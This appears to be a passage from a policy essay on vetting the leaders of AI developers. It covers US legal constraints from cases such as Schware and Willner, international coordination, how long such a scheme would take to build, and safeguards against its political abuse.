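American law restricts both the grounds for refusing a licence and the tests an examiner may use. The leading case on grounds is *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957). New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, had used false names and had a record of arrests. He had no convictions, and he had used the false names partly to get jobs with employers who discriminated against Jews. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him, holding that a state may require good character but that any qualification must have "a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity" to practise law.

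An AI regulator could easily show such a connection for someone who had falsified a safety test, but would struggle to show one for someone who had committed a drugs offence at 19. However, judges usually defer to the government about what is rational, so *Schware* protects better against absurd grounds than against weak evidence. A court might well uphold the use of a personality score that barely predicts bad leadership.

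The Constitution also protects opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court considered claims that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had used her power over insurers to make them drop a gun-rights group. It held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the right to free speech. The same department will house the state's new AI office. An executive who lost approval for criticising the president could rely on this case, but he would have to prove the motive and be willing to sue his own regulator.

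The Americans with Disabilities Act limits psychological testing by employers. An employer may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job, but it may require one afterwards if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. Examinations of current employees must be relevant to the job and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center, a furniture-rental chain, had broken this law by giving employees seeking promotion a standard psychological test that could reveal mental illness. A clinical test for psychopathy would probably count as medical too. Congress could require one anyway, just as federal rules already require psychological assessments at nuclear power stations.

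The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie-detector test, or using the results of one. It also covers similar devices used to judge honesty, which might include some of the brain recordings that supporters of character screening have suggested. Written honesty tests are still legal. The Act exempts the government as an employer and lets defence and intelligence agencies test some contractors' staff. An ordinary AI company's board, however, could not require its chief executive to take a lie-detector test as a condition of the job.

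These laws would push a vetting scheme towards examining records and conduct, where the evidence is also better.

### Developers in other countries

An American authority could not vet the leaders of a developer in Beijing or Paris that did no business in the United States. Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want "to put us in a deep second position" behind China. Vetting should delay companies less than most safety rules, because a company can keep training models while a regulator considers its new head of safety. But the aim is to appoint people who will sometimes choose to wait, so a scheme that worked would slow American companies a little.

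The government could make approval of a foreign company's leaders a condition of selling in the United States or buying American chips. The international forum that Altman proposed would similarly use access to models and markets as leverage, according to The Next Web. This could work on a company that wants American customers, but it would do little about one that publishes its models for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do, because people can copy the files without the company's help.

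Friendly countries could accept one another's approvals and share lists of banned people, so that a founder who lost his licence in California couldn't take over a developer in London. China would be harder to include because American officials probably wouldn't trust its approvals, which might depend on loyalty to the Communist Party as much as on competence. The two governments could still agree on something narrower, such as telling each other when a developer dismisses someone for sabotaging safety controls.

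### The time a scheme takes to build

A parliamentary commission recommended Britain's senior managers regime in June 2013, and it took effect almost three years later, in March 2016. Governments can move faster after a scandal. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a new regulator for company auditors in July 2002, and American audit firms had to register with it by October 2003.

Even the faster timetable may be too slow. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the report's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If Congress passed a law in June 2027 and officials matched the pace of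 the auditors' regulator, AI leaders would have to register by about September 2028. A scheme that started in December 2026 and followed the British timetable would take effect in September 2029.

The forecasts may be wrong. The group has already moved its dates earlier, and it could revise them again. A scheme that began in 2028 might also be useful if people were still running the companies then, since their decisions could matter more than ever. But it would not have covered the decisions they made before it began.

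A government that took the forecasts seriously could begin with the measures that need no examiners. A law could, from the day it took effect, let courts ban leaders for listed kinds of misconduct. It could also require companies to record who approved each training run and release. Boards could start checking references immediately, without any law. Interviews and approval before appointment could come later.

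### Safeguards against abuse

Suppose a president wants to remove a chief executive who has criticised him, and the vetting agency's head is willing to help.

If the grounds were narrow, the agency would need a listed reason before it could act. The list might include fraud, lying to a regulator or the board, hiding a failed safety test, and punishing staff for talking to an outside evaluator. Such a list would have protected Anastaplo, because it would not have included refusing to discuss his politics. But it would also protect an overconfident founder who had done nothing on the list.

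Requiring the agency to give written reasons would make it harder to invent a pretext for removing a leader. If the agency said it was removing a leader for correcting a statement to her board, her lawyers could look for others who had done the same and kept their jobs. To make that comparison possible, the agency would also have to publish its reasons for approvals. It could leave out trade secrets and the names of witnesses.

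She would also need a chance to answer before she lost her post. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court held that a Federal Reserve governor facing dismissal must get at least "some explanation of the evidence at issue," a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. An AI law could set the same minimum.

A full hearing is harder to arrange because much of the evidence would come from employees who fear the executive under review. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a would-be lawyer was entitled to confront people whose accusations had kept him out of the profession. A regulator could reduce the conflict between the right to confront accusers and employees' need for anonymity by using anonymous complaints only as leads and basing its decision on documents and on witnesses who agreed to be named.

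If executives could appeal to a court, the agency would not make the final decision. An appeal would be slow, though, and an executive the agency had ruled against might win a year after her company had replaced her. The law could let her stay in the job during the appeal unless the agency persuaded a judge that this would be dangerous. Applications for new posts need a different rule, because officials can block them by doing nothing. If the agency missed a deadline of, say, 90 days, the candidate could start work provisionally.

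Independent panels are meant to stop the president or the companies from choosing decision-makers who favor them. The agency could draw a panel's three members by lot from a list of retired judges, safety engineers from other industries and AI researchers with no stake in a developer. But under *Slaughter*, the president might be able to dismiss the panel's members too if their decisions were binding.

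Congress could make this less useful to him. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a large majority for each decision, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree when a commission is split between the parties. It warns that such rules can also slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A vetting agency with too few commissioners couldn't punish a critic, but it also couldn't remove someone dangerous.

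The strongest protection would be to require the agency to go to federal court to remove a sitting leader, as the SEC did when it tried to have Musk banned from running listed companies. Federal judges have life tenure, and the president cannot dismiss them.

These safeguards mostly protect leaders from unfair removal. They do much less to stop a president from approving a friend who should have failed, because an approved candidate has no reason to appeal. The law could let others, such as the company's independent directors or a state's attorney general, challenge an approval in court.
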